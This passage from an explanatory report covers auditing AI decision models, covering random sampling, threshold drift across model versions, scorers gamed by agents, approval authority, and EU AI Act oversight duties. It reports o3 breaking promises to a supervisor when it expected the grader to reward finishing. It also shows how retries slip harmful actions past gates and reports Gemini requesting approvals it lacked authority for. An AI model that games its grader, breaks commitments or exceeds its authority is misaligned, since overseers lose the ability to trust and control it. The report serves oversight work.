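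### Sampling the confident decisions

In the example with 100,000 decisions, the program acts on 97,000 without review. If 1% of those are wrong, 970 errors a day go through. If 5% are wrong, 4,850 go through, but the reviewers' queue could look the same because it contains only the other 3,000 cases. Reviewers can't use those cases to estimate the error rate among the confident ones.

A random sample can measure that rate. Checking 300 confident decisions a day adds 10 hours to the review budget. At an error rate of 1%, reviewers will find about three errors a day. After ten days, they will have found about 30 in 3,000 cases, which puts the true rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.4%. If the rate rises to 3%, they will find about nine errors a day. At a true rate of 1%, they would find nine or more on fewer than one day in 200, so the team would notice the rise quickly.

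When Kim and Qardahji tested Microsoft's judge, about a quarter of its verdicts away from the threshold were wrong. A team that reviewed only the doubtful verdicts, those near the threshold, would have no way to discover this.

A simple random sample can miss small groups in which errors are expensive. If 200 of the 97,000 decisions approve refunds above 1,000 dollars, a daily sample of 300 will contain none of them on more than half of days. The team can sample these refunds at a higher rate and then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Customers who write in a less common language may need a separate sample for the same reason.

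Reviewers should also decide sampled cases before they see the model's answer, as the coders of the crash narratives did. Otherwise they may approve that answer by habit, and the audit will find too few errors. A company can also check its reviewers by occasionally adding a case with a known error to their queue. Anthropic did this with dangerous commands in its experiment, which is how it learned that testers missed most of them.

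### A new model behind the old threshold

A threshold that suits one model may be wrong for its successor. Microsoft switched its decision model to a different base model between versions 1 and 1.1, in less than six weeks. Microsoft says the new version is better calibrated and describes thresholds as specific to each application. In general advice on upgrades, it also warns that a new model version can behave differently even when the format of requests and replies stays the same. The workflow will therefore keep applying the old threshold without an error message.

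A company can't judge whether a new model is better from the length of its review queue, because better calibration can itself lengthen the queue. Suppose the old model was overconfident and scored only 3% of its answers below 0.90. A more accurate but more cautious model might score 6% below 0.90, which would double the daily review from 100 hours to 200. A model even more overconfident than the old one might escalate only 1%. That would save 67 hours a day compared with the old model and look like progress, but more errors would go through without review.

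Testing a new version of the model is cheap if the team has kept its audit samples. The labels describe the cases, so they remain valid for the new model as long as the questions and policies stay the same. Rescoring 3,000 stored decisions of 1,000 tokens each costs about 13 cents, and the team can then choose a new threshold without further human work. It should use the random samples for this, because cases that people reviewed when the old model was unsure provide little evidence of where the new one will be confidently wrong.

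Stored labels can't show whether customers have started sending different requests, so the daily samples have to continue after the change. The team also needs to record the model version with every score, because the deployment name in a request to Microsoft's service may stay the same when the model changes. Microsoft's *Model lifecycle retirement* warns that even the weights of a preview model can change.

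Little research exists on how well thresholds carry over from one version of a scorer to another. Tang and Zheng found that nearly all the early studies of Jev used the same version, so its stability across versions was unknown.

### Agents that adapt to the score

A score becomes less reliable as a check when developers also use it to improve the agent. Suppose an agent fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks and a judge model flags 78 of the failures. The developers rewrite the agent's instructions, and its replies now sound more complete, but it still fails on 100 tasks. If the judge flags only 40 of these failures, detected failures have fallen by almost half even though the agent has not improved. New tasks won't reveal the mistake if the same judge grades them, because it will make the same kinds of errors. Human labels on a random sample of tasks would show that the failure rate had not changed.

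Repeated attempts have a similar effect within a single task. If a gate misses a harmful action 10% of the time, and each revised version has an independent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five versions gets through is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row reduces this to 27%. JevAct, the customer-service gate, instead lets the third proposal run without a check.

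Training can create a stronger dependence on the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is an automated process that scores the model's output, and the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, also use the word for a monitor that checks a model in use. The two motives usually lead to the same behavior, so the researchers had to separate them:

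1. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages.
2. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
3. Both copies received a coding task that required a forbidden tool. They first had to promise a supervisor not to use it, so they could finish only by breaking the promise.

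The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it expected the grader to favor. In tests of programming style, such as the choice of quotation marks, the model also chose the grader's preferred option more often as training went on. An open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests showed the same tendency. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

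These versions of o3 had no safety training, and none of the graders was a decision model used as a gate, so the percentages don't predict how a finished product would behave. But they show that a model can learn to do what a scorer rewards even when its developers want something else. If developers train an agent with a judge's score as its reward, a high score from that judge is no longer independent evidence of good behavior. The developers need a different evaluator and human labels that they never use for training.

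Attackers can also manipulate decision models. The studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed show that this can change many correct answers, so a score should not be the only protection against attacks.

### Who may approve

A reviewer can judge a project acceptable without having permission to approve it. Canale tested this distinction by having three LLMs review 300 invented company projects. The reviewers could approve a project with a known defect if a standing mandate allowed it and they set a condition, such as finishing the emergency instructions before launch. A separate program checked each request against the mandate.

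| Reviewer | Approval requests | Rejected by the program | Reviews with the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 864 | 466 (54%) | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 394 | 40 (10%) | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 216 | 14 (6%) | 95% |

The log of rejected requests shows that Gemini regularly asked for approvals the program had to refuse. An overseer who saw only the decisions would miss this and conclude that Gemini needed no supervision. The test doesn't show what would have happened without the program, but it is a good reason to keep the authority to approve outside the model. A program that uses a decision model should also keep that authority outside the model, because even a probability of 0.99 doesn't authorize an agent to spend the company's money.

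The share of correct decisions also overstates how much of the work a model reviewer can complete alone. Canale counted a review as successful only if the decision, findings, required actions, evidence and authorization were all correct. By this standard, Gemini passed all five or six of a project's reviews in 77% of projects, Luna in 42% and DeepSeek in 25%. Many of the failures were errors in quoting evidence, which an organization may consider minor. An ordinary program given the same rules and structured facts passed every review, so overseers may not need to rely on a model's judgment when the rules are this explicit.

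Adjusting a scorer's threshold cannot make up for missing information. In one example, two versions of a project had identical text in all 26 Word documents, but a separate data file recorded a different supplier-check result in each version. The correct decision was to approve one version and send the other back for changes. Neither a model nor a person could get both right from the Word documents alone. When a reviewer keeps making the same error, the overseer should first check what information the reviewer receives.

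### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" systems, but this duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, until an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed it (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and from August 2028 for the remaining high-risk systems (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Mills also reports that the duty itself is unchanged.

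Annex III of the EU AI Act includes software that selects job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or triages emergency patients. Under Article 14, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

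Most uses in the earlier examples, such as routing help-desk tickets, ranking search results and checking a coding agent's commands, are not on the list. The Act also exempts narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk, such as sorting incoming documents into categories, unless the system profiles people. The duty depends on the use, not the type of model, so a company that uses the same decision model to sort invoices and rank job applicants could have this duty only for the ranking.

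For uses on the list, a button that lets a person approve each decision may not be enough. If reviewers stop only 5% of dangerous decisions, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, their oversight is hard to call effective. A company that measures its reviewers' catch rate and checks a sample of high-confidence decisions would have better evidence that its oversight works than one that only records who clicked "approve".

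Since 2 August 2026, Mills reports, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. This rule covers customer-service agents but doesn't give customers a say in what the agents decide. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, software may make a decision alone that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person only in certain cases. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on that probability.
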